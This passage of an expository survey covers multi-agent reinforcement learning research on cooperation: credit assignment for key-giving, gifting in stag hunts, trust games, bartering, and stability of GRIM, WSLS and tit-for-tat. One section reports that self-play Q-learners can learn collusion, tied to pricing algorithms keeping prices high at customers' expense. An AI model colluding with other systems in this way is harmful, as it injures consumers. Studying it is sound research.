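This is a problem of credit assignment, or working out which earlier action led to a reward. The collective reward arrives when the partner opens its door, perhaps many steps after the gift and out of the giver's sight. Malenfant and Richards first told the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key, but this did not help.

Malenfant and Richards then also showed each agent its own last action. Because the networks have a memory, an agent could now remember dropping the key and connect that with the later reward. Agents trained with a plain actor-critic method began to earn the collective reward much more often than random agents. The order of events mattered, since success fell almost to zero when agents were given their last eight actions in shuffled order.

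It is not obvious why this information helped so much, since an agent that has a memory and knows when it is holding the key should already be able to infer when it dropped it. Perhaps the direct signal was easier to learn from. The last action also didn't help MAPPO, QMIX or COMA, another team method. MAPPO limits how far each update can change the policy, and Malenfant and Richards suspect that this hurts it when the reward for giving keeps changing, but they don't establish the cause.

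Even the successful agents showed large swings in how often they earned the collective reward. Malenfant and Richards trace this to the partner's learning. In the simplified calculation, the value of dropping the key depends on q, which changes whenever the partner's policy changes. An ordinary policy-gradient learner does not account for these changes.

Their remedy is an extra term in the gradient, which they call a correction term. They first separate the agent's expected return into the reward for its own door and the collective reward. The extra term concerns only the collective part:

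correction = ∇ᵢ∇ⱼ J_c × 1 / E[log π_c]

Here J_c is the expected collective reward, discounted for delay, and ∇ᵢ and ∇ⱼ are derivatives with respect to the two agents' adjustable numbers. Taking both derivatives estimates how the effect of one agent's policy on the collective reward changes as the other agent's policy changes. The corresponding quantity in the simplified calculation is 0.67, the amount the slope in p rises per unit increase in q. The last factor gives the correction more weight when the partner's final action is easier to predict.

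Computing this requires access to the partner's policy, so Malenfant and Richards also tried a "self-correction" version in which each agent uses its own policy instead. They justify the substitution by noting that both agents share the collective reward and have the same best policy.

Over 26,000 episodes, agents with and without the correction reached fairly high success rates. The correction mainly made success steadier, and self-correction made it steadiest. It also outperformed LOLA, an earlier method that uses the partner's policy to anticipate how the partner will learn. When Malenfant and Richards reversed the sign of the self-correction term, the agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it, so the term seems to affect giving itself. But the method requires knowing in advance which part of the reward is collective, which agents may not know in less tidy settings.

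### Changing the reward for a hidden gift

Malenfant and Richards also changed the rewards for actor-critic agents that could see their last action. Agents learned to cooperate faster when they received a reward of 1 for dropping the key after opening their door. Like the bonus for sharing information, this reward benefits the producer directly. Penalising agents for holding on to a used key backfired, because they avoided picking it up at all. Removing the reward for opening one's own door, so that only the collective reward remained, also greatly reduced success. The individual reward had apparently helped agents learn what the key was for.

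When the researchers removed the collective reward, dropping a used key became free production in the strict sense, and the agents never opened both doors. If reward alone influenced whether agents dropped a used key, we would expect their behavior to drift, with some still dropping it by chance. They may have stopped because dropping the key too early still lost them the reward for their own door, so they learned to hold it until they reached the door and then kept holding it afterwards.

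## High-trust equilibria and how learners reach them

An agent that drops its key in the Manitokan task needs its partner to open the second door, but it loses nothing if the partner fails. In the donation game, an agent that produces first loses c at once and may get nothing back. *Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as the willingness to act for another's benefit in the expectation that the other will return part of the gain. The trusting agent makes itself vulnerable because it can't control what the other does next. In a learning program, the expectation may be only a score that earlier returns have raised.

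"High-trust equilibrium" has no single standard definition. Here it means an equilibrium in which agents produce before any return is secured and do little checking. Three other arrangements can look the same from outside.

**Unconditional giving.** Two agents that always cooperate (ALLC) produce as much as two trusting agents. But their behaviour is not an equilibrium when producing lowers an agent's own reward, because either would gain by switching to always defecting (ALLD).

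An agent that practices guarded reciprocity gives only after it has received something, or when it can take the gift back. For example, it might defect in the first round and then copy its partner's last move. Two such agents never start producing, so both earn 0. If one meets a tit-for-tat (TFT) player, the two take turns producing and each averages 1 a round, half of what each would earn if both played TFT.

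In an **enforced exchange**, the rules of the environment carry out both halves of a deal, so neither side is vulnerable or needs to trust the other.

TFT meets only part of the definition, because it produces first but checks every move its partner makes. If seeing that move reduced a TFT player's payoff by 0.1 each round, an agent that stopped looking would earn 0.1 more per round for as long as the partner kept cooperating. *Trust or Check* (2026), a study of when users trust AI systems and when they monitor them, finds that the outcome depends partly on how much monitoring reduces a user's payoff. In its learning experiments, trustworthiness was more robust when several user strategies coexisted.

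### How much trust is needed

Suppose an agent has to choose between TFT and ALLD before a repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and its partner faces the same choice. If they expect to play n rounds, the agent's total payoffs are these:

| | Partner plays TFT | Partner plays ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays TFT** | 2n | −1 |
| **Agent plays ALLD** | 3 | 0 |

Two TFT players earn 2 each in every round. A TFT player that meets a defector loses 1 in the first round and then stops producing, and the defector takes 3 once. Choosing TFT is therefore a bet. The agent loses 1 if the partner defects and gains 2n − 3 if the partner reciprocates. If q is the probability that the partner plays TFT, the bet is worth taking when

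q > 1 / [2(n − 1)]

or, for any b and c, when q > c / [(b − c)(n − 1)].

With about 2 rounds expected, an agent should choose tit-for-tat (TFT) only if its partner does so with probability above 1/2. With about 10 rounds, the threshold falls to 1/18, or less than 6%, because the possible gain grows from 1 to 17 while the possible loss stays at 1. An agent that expects a long relationship can therefore reasonably produce first even with very little confidence in its partner. An agent that expects 1.5 rounds or fewer should not choose TFT, however confident it is in its partner.

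### Basins of attraction and the stag hunt

The same threshold helps predict where learning will lead. Suppose two policy-gradient learners choose TFT with probabilities p and q. The slope of the first agent's payoff with respect to p is 2(n − 1)q − 1, which is positive only when q is above the threshold. If both agents start above it, each becomes more likely to choose TFT, which increases the other's incentive to do the same. If both start below it, they push each other towards ALLD.

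An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Two agents that each start with a 10% chance of choosing tit-for-tat will learn to cooperate when they expect 10 rounds and to defect when they expect 2. Cooperation and defection are equilibria in both cases, but the basin for cooperation is larger when the agents expect 10 rounds. When one agent's chance of choosing tit-for-tat starts above the threshold for cooperation and the other's starts below it, the result depends on which agent crosses the threshold first.

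Game theorists call this structure the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can forage alone for a smaller, certain meal. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which both agents receive 2 if they hunt together, and an agent that forages receives 1 whatever the other does. An agent that hunts alone receives r, a negative number representing an injury. Hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts with probability above (1 − r)/(2 − r), which is 75% when r is −2, 87.5% when r is −6 and about 92% when r is −10. Agents that start by choosing at random will therefore usually learn to forage, although both would be better off hunting together.

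Hunting together is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives both agents a higher payoff. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone. At r = −6, that product is 1 × 1 = 1 for hunting and 7 × 7 = 49 for foraging, so foraging is risk-dominant. In the ten-round choice between TFT and ALLD, the product is 17 × 17 = 289 for TFT and 1 for ALLD, so the cooperative equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

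### Gifts that enlarge the basin

Wang and colleagues tried to steer learners towards hunting without changing what they cared about. Besides hunting or foraging, each agent could give 10 of its own reward to the other. In a one-shot game, an agent always does better by keeping the 10, so nobody gives in any equilibrium, the equilibria are the same as before, and gifts can matter only while the agents are still learning.

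They trained deep Q-learners 1,024 times in each version of the game. The percentages of runs that ended in hunting were these:

| Stag hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (r = −2) | 25.4 | 22.0 |
| Medium risk (r = −6) | 8.6 | 21.4 |
| High risk (r = −10) | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Medium risk, four agents | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Medium risk, repeated 10 times | 0.0 | 19.7 |

Gifts helped most when hunting alone was most dangerous. The small decline at low risk could be due to chance, though Wang and colleagues suggest the extra actions made exploration harder. Even with gifts, about four runs in five ended in foraging.

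Wang and colleagues also calculated the basins directly, using exact gradients, and found that gifts enlarged the basin for hunting. They attribute this to a gift reducing the recipient's risk. That doesn't fit their equations very well, because the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so on average the gift adds the same amount to both choices.

The effect in these equations must come from the giver's side. Giving away 10 lowers the agent's average return so much that both actions without a gift look good by comparison. Learning strengthens whichever of them the agent already takes more often. By the same equations, at r = −6, a pair that starts out hunting 70% of the time and giving half the time ends up hunting. Without gifts, it would have to start out hunting more than 87.5% of the time. On this account, gifts mainly help agents that already lean towards hunting.

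### Learning to trust and to be trustworthy

In the stag hunt, both agents take the same risk at the same moment. In the trust game, a standard experiment in economics, one agent, the investor, takes the risk, and the other, the trustee, can exploit it. The investor has 1 unit of money and can keep it or hand it to the trustee. The game triples any money handed over, and the trustee then returns half or keeps everything. If the investor keeps its money, it has 1 and the trustee has 0. If it invests, each ends up with 1.5 when the trustee returns half, but the investor has 0 and the trustee has 3 when the trustee keeps everything. If the game is played only once, the trustee does best to keep everything, so the investor should not hand its money over.

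In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had two Q-learners play this game repeatedly and swap roles after each round. Each learner had one table of scores for investing and another for returning, and could see what happened in the previous round. When the learning rate α was small and the discount factor γ was large, the combination of investing and returning grew to more than 60% of play. At other values of α and γ, trust mostly did not develop.

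With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, trust first collapsed and then recovered:

1. Early on, keeping the money pays the trustee more than returning half. Investors lose money and mostly stop investing within about a hundred rounds.
2. Betrayal now earns the trustee nothing, because there is no money to keep. Its score falls until returning has the higher score.
3. An investor that invests after a return makes a profit, so it invests again. The trustee in turn finds that new investments follow its returns. Each agent's success raises the other's score for cooperating.

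By the end, trustees returned the money in nearly every situation. Investors invested after trustees returned the money and withheld after a betrayal, which gave trustees a reason to keep returning it.

This feedback weakens when α is large, because the latest rounds overwrite what the agent learned from earlier ones, and when γ is small, because the agent values the next investment too little for it to outweigh the extra 1.5 from betrayal. Random mistakes also weaken trust, which fell steadily as Zheng and colleagues raised the exploration rate.

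These agents produce first, but they are not trusting in the sense of rarely checking. The investor observes the trustee every round, including what the trustee would have done when there was no investment. An investor that has withdrawn can therefore learn, without risking money, that the trustee has reformed. Real investors seldom have that information, and without it trust would probably be harder to restore.

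The size of the return also matters. Trust did not develop when the investor got back less than about a third of the tripled sum, the point below which it loses money. Trust also failed to develop when the trustee had to return more than about 80%, and it reached its highest levels only when the trustee could keep at least half. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a demand for fairness, but self-interest alone may explain it. If an investor withholds for only one round after a betrayal, a trustee can betray it every other round. The trustee then keeps the whole tripled sum once every two rounds, which earns it as much as keeping half every round.

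### Strangers instead of partners

Trust is less certain to recover among many agents. In *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 investors and 120 trustees, with each investor meeting a random trustee every round. The learning rate was again 0.1 and the investors' discount factor 0.9. Even with the most generous payoffs, the investor invested and the trustee made an honest return in no more than about 21% of meetings. For most of the intermediate and high multipliers they tracked over time, this share peaked after 3,000 to 4,000 rounds and then declined.

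More generous payoffs led to more investment but did not make trustees more honest. When the game multiplied investments by about 5.4, trustees honoured roughly 47% of them, which is close to chance. At that multiplier, an investor that weighs gains and losses equally profits if trustees honour just 37%. Investing was therefore profitable on average even though trustees had not learned to be trustworthy, so the feedback between the two roles was largely missing.

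Random matching probably contributed to this. An investor meets any particular trustee only once in 120 rounds on average, so a trustee that betrays an investor loses little if that investor later refuses to invest. A large population is not in itself the obstacle, since investing and returning reached about 70% when Zheng and colleagues placed 50 agents in a line and let each play only with its two neighbours.

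The two studies also differ in exploration rate and run length. Guo and colleagues' agents explored five times as often. Their main runs lasted 12,000 rounds, whereas Zheng and colleagues' pairs took about a million rounds to settle completely, so some of the missing trust might have appeared later. When Guo and colleagues extended three settings to 36,000 rounds, trust recovered late in one and kept declining in the other two.

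### Building a trust state into the learner

Ordinary Q-learners have no variable for trust. We call their behaviour trusting when their scores lead them to take a risk. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, instead add an explicit trust value to an existing learner. They call the method Emergent Trust Learning. The trust value T lies between −1 and 1, and the agent updates it after each step:

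T ← T + w₁s − w₂d + w₃(T̄ − T)

The support signal s, between 0 and 1, measures how favourable the outcome was. The dissatisfaction signal d measures harm, risk or unfairness, and T̄ is a long-run average of trust. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how strongly s, d and T̄ count. For example, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 and both T and T̄ at 0.5, T would rise to 0.6 after a fully good outcome and then fall to about 0.4 after a bad one with d = 1.

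Trust affects behaviour mainly by changing how much the agent explores. When T is above 0.5 and the situation looks stable, the agent usually takes the action it rates best; otherwise it experiments more. Its exploration rate grows by 10% per step while trust fluctuates and shrinks by 0.5% per step once trust is steady. The agent also keeps separate records of recent and long-term experience. It does not need to know who the other agents are or exchange messages with them.

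The agents receive no reward for cooperating, but the designer still decides what counts as support. In one suggested version, the signal s measures how much of a shared resource remains nearby. An agent with that signal is in effect designed to treat a healthy resource as a good sign, whereas an ordinary self-interested learner would have to discover this.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in three environments. One was a grid world where agents harvested tiles that then needed time to recover. Over 30 runs, agents with the trust state clashed over tiles less often than the same learners without it, and they left more of the resource unharvested at the end of an episode.

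In the Tower, four agents live on four floors, and a platform with four units of food descends from the top. Each agent can take up to two units when the platform passes. If everyone takes one, all can survive, but if the top two agents take two each, the others get nothing. The agents move to random floors after every round and the group eats all four units either way, so each agent averages one unit per round whether the group is greedy or restrained. Greed does worse because it makes meals irregular and agents can starve, which carries a penalty of 1.

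Agents with the trust state kept a success rate above 90%, while ordinary Q-learners and agents using Monte Carlo control, which learns from complete episodes, never settled at a high rate. But the trust-state agents' rate was high from the beginning of training, which could mean that the method's starting settings already favoured restraint. The result therefore isn't strong evidence that the agents learned restraint.

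Chen and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which they forced every agent to take two units for the first 200 episodes. Success stayed near zero during that period. Once the agents could choose for themselves, success rose and passed 90% after about 3,000 episodes. However, all the agents were released at the same time, so we can't tell from this test how they would cope with one neighbour that kept taking two units.

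The third environment was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 500 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. The learner started each match afresh and faced fixed strategies, including always cooperate (ALLC), always defect (ALLD), tit-for-tat (TFT) and some that changed their behaviour partway through. Against ALLD, it lost some early rounds and then cooperated less as its trust fell. Against TFT, its trust rose and the two mostly cooperated.

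The agent had the highest success rate of all the strategies, where success meant averaging more than 2.5 points per round in a match. That measure is poorly suited to testing defence against defectors. No strategy can average more than 1 point per round against ALLD, so a match with ALLD counts as a failure however well the agent protects itself. The ranking therefore depends on matches with partners that cooperate at least some of the time, and exploiting them counts as success just as cooperating with them does. The drop in the agent's cooperation against ALLD is better evidence that it can withdraw its trust.

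### Trade with and without a guarantee

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reported in 2022 that simulated apple and banana farmers in Fruit Market consistently learned to trade when the environment itself swapped their fruit. They did not learn to trade when they could only drop an item or give it to someone, which meant that one farmer had to go first.

An agent has no reason to hand over fruit until others have learned to give something back, and others can't learn to repay gifts that nobody makes. Fruit Market removes this problem, along with the need for trust, by enforcing exchange through an automatic swap. Its designers do not regard it as a social dilemma. Its agents learn a good deal about what to grow and what price to accept, but we can infer little from their success about whether they would produce first without a guaranteed return.

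The Trading Game, which *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2023, has no such guarantee. Four agents collect fruits on one side of a map and greens on the other. An agent that eats both kinds of food at once receives a reward of 1 per step, compared with 0.1 for eating only one. Agents can put food on the ground and pick it up, but the game has no action for trading. At night they lose up to 10 points per step unless they stay near a campfire, so they spend half their time close together with little else to do.

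For about the first 55,000 training iterations, the agents sat by the fire and ate what they had collected. Then they began to exchange food. To trade, two agents stand a cell apart, and one drops half a unit of food. If its partner also drops half a unit, they change places and pick up each other's food. In four of five training runs, the agents formed two pairs that traded this way every night.

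An agent has more to gain than to lose by offering first. If it loses half a unit, it gives up about 0.5 in later reward, while a completed exchange brings it about 4.5. Ignoring delay, the offer is worth making if the partner reciprocates more than 10% of the time. The agents still guarded against cheating. The researchers took control of each agent in turn and tried to cheat its regular partner, either by grabbing the food without giving any or by taking back their own offer. The partner retrieved its food every time. Standing a cell apart gives an agent time to do this, so the exchange is closer to guarded reciprocity than to high trust.

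Outsiders had more success at stealing food. When the researchers steered an agent from one pair towards the other pair, they stole food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the thief, while others refused to trade when it was near or stopped trading after a theft. The agents had learned to guard against the partner they dealt with every night, but their defences against others were uneven. Their willingness to trade could also depend on the partner. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, some agents traded almost normally with a substitute and others did not trade at all.

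In the fifth run, one agent collected both kinds of food, leaving the other three to share the rest. One of these three regularly dropped some greens for a second agent, then went to trade with the third while the second collected them. When the researchers stopped it from dropping the greens, the second agent got in the way of the trade. The researchers compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food because defending it would leave the animal worse off than losing it. The giver receives no food for its greens but can trade without interference, so this is repaid production.

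Trade sometimes began with agents giving away surplus food. When the researchers made one food more plentiful, agents that had more of it than they could eat often dropped some and got nothing back. Agents with the scarcer food later began to offer some in return, and regular exchange followed. Production that requires no sacrifice can thus give other agents something to respond to, which production that does require one rarely does at the start of learning.

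Without the night penalty that kept agents together at the campfire, they still dropped food they didn't need, but others rarely gave anything in return. With a penalty of 3 instead of 10, agents stayed out to collect both foods themselves, traded less and earned less in total. The penalty both keeps agents together and lowers the reward for gathering both foods alone, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the trade was due to repeated contact with the same partner and how much to the greater need for one.

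## When production pays later through partners or a shared resource

In games much smaller than the Trading Game, we can calculate exactly when a later return is large enough to keep an agent producing. The return can come from a partner that responds to what the agent did, or from a shared resource that becomes less productive when agents withhold.

### A test for stable behaviour

Geng and colleagues use one test for all of these games. It starts with a candidate behaviour, which gives each agent one action for every situation it can observe. Suppose that all the agents follow this behaviour. For each agent and each situation, we then calculate the discounted return from taking an action once and following the candidate behaviour from then on:

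Q(s, a) = expected reward now + γ × expected Q(s′, prescribed action in s′)

If the prescribed action has strictly the highest return in every situation and for every agent, the behaviour is a stable resting point of learning. This holds for Q-learning and for actor-critic learning. If another action does better in even one situation, Q-learners cannot settle on that behaviour. (The false equilibrium in the one-shot donation game falls outside this test because neither action there keeps the higher score.)

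The behaviour is stable because the prescribed action's return exceeds the alternative's by a margin. Suppose this margin is at least 1 in every situation, and a run of bad luck shifts some scores by up to 0.4. The prescribed actions still have the highest scores, so no agent changes its behaviour. Each agent is then learning in an unchanging environment, and its scores return to their correct values.

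This is stricter than the usual definition of equilibrium. The prescribed action must be strictly better than every alternative, even in situations that agents following the behaviour would never reach. Those situations matter because exploring agents sometimes reach them and learn from what happens there.

The test assumes small learning rates and covers only small disturbances, so we can't use it to predict where agents with very different starting scores will end up. If exploration is rare, always defecting passes the test in every game that Geng and colleagues studied with it, except the Stag Hunt's neighbours in which cooperating brings an immediate benefit.

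That includes the repeated donation game and both shared-resource games described below, so all three have an equilibrium in which nobody produces, alongside any cooperative equilibria.

### Partners who meet again

In the repeated donation game, two agents play many rounds, and each sees what both did in the previous round. This creates four possible situations: both cooperated, only the agent did, only its partner did, or neither did. A rule specifies whether the agent cooperates in each situation, so there are 16 possible rules. Geng and colleagues find that only three of them can pass the test when both agents use the same rule and exploration is very rare.

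| Rule used by both agents | Stable when | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | always | always |
| GRIM | γ > c/b | γ > 1/3 |
| WSLS | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 1/2 |
| TFT | never | never |
| ALLC | never | never |

Under GRIM, an agent cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the last round. Two such agents that have been cooperating each earn b − c in every round, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that defects gets b once and then nothing, because neither agent will cooperate again. Cooperating is better when

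(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b

which simplifies to γ > c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3. At γ = 0.2, cooperating is worth only 2.5, so the agent should defect. Once cooperation has broken down, the partner will defect whatever the agent does, so producing would only lose it c.

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) punishes a defection more briefly. An agent using it cooperates if both agents made the same move in the last round, and defects if their moves differed. If one agent defects while the other cooperates, both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both go back to cooperating. The defector gains c in the first round and loses b − c in the second, and later rounds are unaffected. Defecting therefore lowers the agent's return when γ(b − c) > c, which gives the threshold in the table.

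Because WSLS imposes only one round of punishment, it requires more patience than GRIM. It also requires b to be more than twice c, since otherwise one lost round of cooperation can never outweigh the gain from defecting.

### Why tit-for-tat fails the test

In the previous section, tit-for-tat (TFT) could be an equilibrium because each agent chose only between TFT and always defecting. Here an agent can learn a separate response to each situation, and TFT is no longer an equilibrium.

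A partner playing TFT copies the agent's current move in the next round. Cooperating therefore lowers the agent's reward by c now and raises it by b one round later, whatever happened in the last round. The agent should always cooperate if γb is greater than c, even after the partner has defected, and never cooperate if γb is less than c. TFT is never the best response to another TFT player, because it requires the agent to cooperate in some situations and defect in others.

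Suppose γ is 0.9 and the partner has just defected by accident. If the agent retaliates, the two agents take turns defecting, and the agent's return is about 11. If it cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating and its return is 20. An agent that encounters enough accidents will learn to stop retaliating. But once both agents have stopped retaliating, they always cooperate (ALLC), and each can gain by defecting.

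### Why GRIM is fragile

GRIM passes the test when exploration is very rare, but agents that explore more gain little from it. With ε = 0.1, each agent makes an accidental move in 5% of rounds, so cooperation between two GRIM players breaks down after about ten rounds on average. It resumes only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds. By this calculation, they spend about 97.5% of their time in the punishment phase, so they rarely produce, although the behaviour can still be stable.

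GRIM is not stable for very patient agents, because they can learn to do better by cooperating during the punishment phase, which GRIM forbids. When an agent does this, there is a small chance that its partner will cooperate by accident in the same round and restart mutual cooperation. The more the agent values the future, the more that chance is worth to it. With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, trying to restart cooperation becomes better than defecting once γ exceeds about 0.97, according to Geng and colleagues' formula.

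WSLS players recover from a single mistake within two rounds, so exploration does them less harm. At ε = 0.1, the discount factor they need rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. But if ε is above about 0.23, no discount factor is high enough, because accidental defections make the return on cooperating too unreliable.

Geng and colleagues also simulated Q-learners that started from always defecting (ALLD), with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. Exploration declined from fully random play to ε = 0.01. The agents moved from ALLD to WSLS, which is stable at those final settings, whereas GRIM is unstable.

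### A proof that learners can leave defection

The stability test doesn't show how agents get from one equilibrium to another. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners can move from always defecting to WSLS. Their proof covers players that remember only the previous round and learn through self-play, in which both use the same table of scores.

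The agents start by defecting in every situation, and they have just both defected. The proof also requires optimistic starting scores, meaning that the agents initially expect more from cooperating after a mutual defection than they would really earn by defecting for ever. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.6, these starting scores satisfy the conditions:

| Last round | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting |
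|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 1 | 3 |
| Both cooperated | 4 | 4.5 |

Without exploration, learning then proceeds in three steps:

1. Both agents keep defecting and earn 0, so the score for defecting after mutual defection falls from 3 towards 0. The score for cooperating stays at 1 because nobody tries it. Once the score for defecting drops below 1, both agents cooperate after mutual defection.
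2. The agents still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. Bertrand and colleagues call this rule lose-shift. The score for defecting after mutual cooperation now falls towards 1.9, which is what alternating is really worth from there. When it drops below 4, the agents start to cooperate after mutual cooperation as well.
3. Both agents now cooperate in every round. The score for doing so rises from 4 towards its true value of 5, while the score for defecting stays where it was, so the agents have no reason to switch back.

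The starting scores have to lie in the right ranges. In this example, the score for cooperating after mutual defection must be between 0 and about 1.9. If it were below 0, the agents would never leave the first step. The score for cooperating after mutual cooperation must be between about 1.9 and 5. If it were below about 1.9, the agents would keep alternating.

Optimism also sustained the false equilibrium in the one-shot game, where the agents were wrong about what they gained by cooperating. Here optimism only leads them to try cooperating. Once they are cooperating, continuing to cooperate is the better choice if γ is above 1/2.

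In this version, though, the agents learn only part of WSLS. Two players with the same scores and no exploration always make the same move, so they never face a situation in which their moves differed. The part of the rule that punishes a defector, by defecting in that situation, therefore comes only from their starting scores and is never tested.

Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that explore. If the learning and exploration rates are small enough, accidental actions are too rare to change the other scores much before each change of rule. The agents then reach a cooperative rule with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. But the theorem's cooperative rules include lose-shift as well as WSLS, and agents that alternate under lose-shift earn only half as much as agents that always cooperate.

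They checked this by running 100 simulated trials of 2,000 rounds at each setting. Smaller learning and exploration rates made cooperation more likely. No trial led to cooperation when the agents took the lower-scoring action 20% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 0.4 in Geng and colleagues' formulas.

### The check with neural networks

A designer can set the starting scores in a table directly, but a neural network's starting scores depend on its random initial weights. Bertrand and colleagues therefore first trained a small deep Q-network against a random player for 500 iterations. Defecting is the best response to a random player, so the network learned to defect. Its scores were also optimistic because they came from playing a fairly generous partner. The network then played against itself while its exploration rate declined.

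The deep learner ended up playing WSLS, but by a different route from the one in the proof. It began to cooperate first after it had cooperated and its partner had defected, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. It went back to defecting in the first of these situations only at around 6,000 iterations. This is evidence that the outcome doesn't depend on using a table, but it doesn't confirm that deep learners follow the steps in the proof. Practice against a random player doesn't always satisfy the proof's conditions either. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.6, such practice would give cooperation after mutual defection a score of 2.75, above the permitted range.

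Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that self-play is the main limitation. Two agents with separate tables can change their rules at different times, and one may exploit the other in the meantime. Bertrand and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which separate learners switched between several rules but played WSLS most of the time. Geng and colleagues' learners also reached WSLS with separate tables, so the proof seems to depend on self-play more than the result does.

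Bertrand and colleagues call this behaviour collusion because they are interested in companies that let algorithms set prices. Two sellers that keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only where several competitors had adopted them.

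### A resource that degrades

Partners who meet again have to watch each other and respond to a defection. When agents share a resource, a defection can instead degrade the resource. Geng and colleagues study this in a donation game with two states. In the productive state A, a gift is worth b_A to the recipient, and in the degraded state B it is worth only b_B. Producing lowers the producer's payoff by c in both states. The next round takes place in state A if both agents cooperate and in state B if either defects. The agents can see which state they are in but don't need to remember what anyone did.

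Suppose that both agents always produce, whatever the state. An agent that withholds once saves c. The next round then takes place in state B instead of A, so the agent receives b_B instead of b_A. Since both agents produce in that round, the resource recovers straight afterwards. Withholding therefore gains c now and loses b_A − b_B one round later, and producing in both states is stable when

γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

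With b_A = 3, b_B = 1.5 and c = 1, γ must be above 2/3. The same calculation applies in state B, where withholding delays the recovery by a round.

Agents can also produce in state A and withhold in state B. This works like GRIM, because one defection degrades the resource and nobody repairs it. It needs only γ > c/b_A, or 1/3 in this example, but it shares GRIM's weakness, because the resource recovers only if both agents produce by accident at the same time. In simulations with b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, Q-learners that began by defecting consistently learned to produce in both states.

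### Why unconditional production can last here

Always producing is never stable between repeated partners, because a partner that always produces doesn't respond when the other withholds. But if they share a resource, withholding degrades it, so the agent that withheld receives less even if its partner keeps producing.

Producing in both states of the shared resource is also closer to a high-trust equilibrium than anything repeated partners can learn in these games. WSLS players produce after mutual defection without assurance of a return, but they check their partner's move in every round. Agents that produce in both states don't have to check anything, since they would produce whatever they saw.

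They can do without checking only because a single defection is certain to damage the resource. Production in the two-state game is stable because this rule gives every agent a large influence on the resource. In Clean Up, an agent that stops cleaning while four others continue may do little harm, so it can gain by free-riding.

### How large a group can be

In larger groups each agent usually has less influence. Geng and colleagues' two-state public goods game shows how quickly this undermines production. Contributions are multiplied by r_A in the good state and by a smaller number, r_B, in the bad one. The chance that the good state turns bad equals the fraction of agents that withheld, and the bad state turns good only if everyone contributes. Contributing in both states is stable when the group size k satisfies

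k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1.

Both conditions come from comparing what an agent saves by withholding with what it can expect to lose. With r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5, γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the side condition holds, since 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The limit is 4.35, so groups of up to four can sustain production. A group of three does not face a true dilemma, because with r_A = 3 each agent gets its whole contribution back in the good state. Four is therefore the only group size at which the shared resource solves a true dilemma.

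In the good state, an agent that withholds gains 1 − 3/k. It also causes a bad round with probability 1/k, and a bad round would reduce its payoff by 1.5, or 1.35 after discounting.

| Good state | Group of four | Group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by withholding | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Expected later loss | 0.34 | 0.27 |

In the bad state, an agent that withholds always prevents the recovery, so it loses the full 1.35. Withholding can never save it as much as 1, so contributing is the better choice in a group of any size, as the side condition guarantees. Agents in a group of five would therefore still have reason to repair the resource, but not to maintain it afterwards.

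More patience hardly raises the limit in this example, which reaches only 4.5 even as γ approaches 1. Making the damage last longer has a larger effect. If a unanimous contribution restores the good state only a quarter of the time, Geng and colleagues' general formula allows groups of up to seven, because an agent that causes damage expects to suffer from it for longer. But if recovery is much less likely than that, contributing in the bad state may no longer be worthwhile, and the permitted group size falls again.

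Agents that contribute only in the good state could sustain groups of up to 20 at these values, because they would never repair damage and so have more to lose. But one accidental defection could ruin the resource, which would then recover only if all 20 agents contributed by accident in the same round.

Geng and colleagues simulated 105 agents who played in overlapping groups, with r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999. Agents learned to contribute in both states when groups had three members, and did so less often as groups grew. In groups of three, they learned to contribute sooner when each agent belonged to fewer groups. Geng and colleagues attribute this to noisier updates, which help agents escape defection.

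### Keeping a needed partner alive

In the games so far, receiving a gift doesn't make an agent better at producing afterwards. A gift of blood can help a vampire bat produce later, because a bat that goes without blood for two nights may starve, and a starving bat can't bring back food for anyone. *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019) models this situation with two agents that care only about their own food.

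Each night, one of the two agents, picked at random, goes out to gather. A healthy gatherer brings back one unit of food and an exhausted one brings back nothing. The gatherer either splits the food equally or keeps a larger share. An agent needs at least half a unit to be healthy the next night, so only an equal split keeps both agents healthy.

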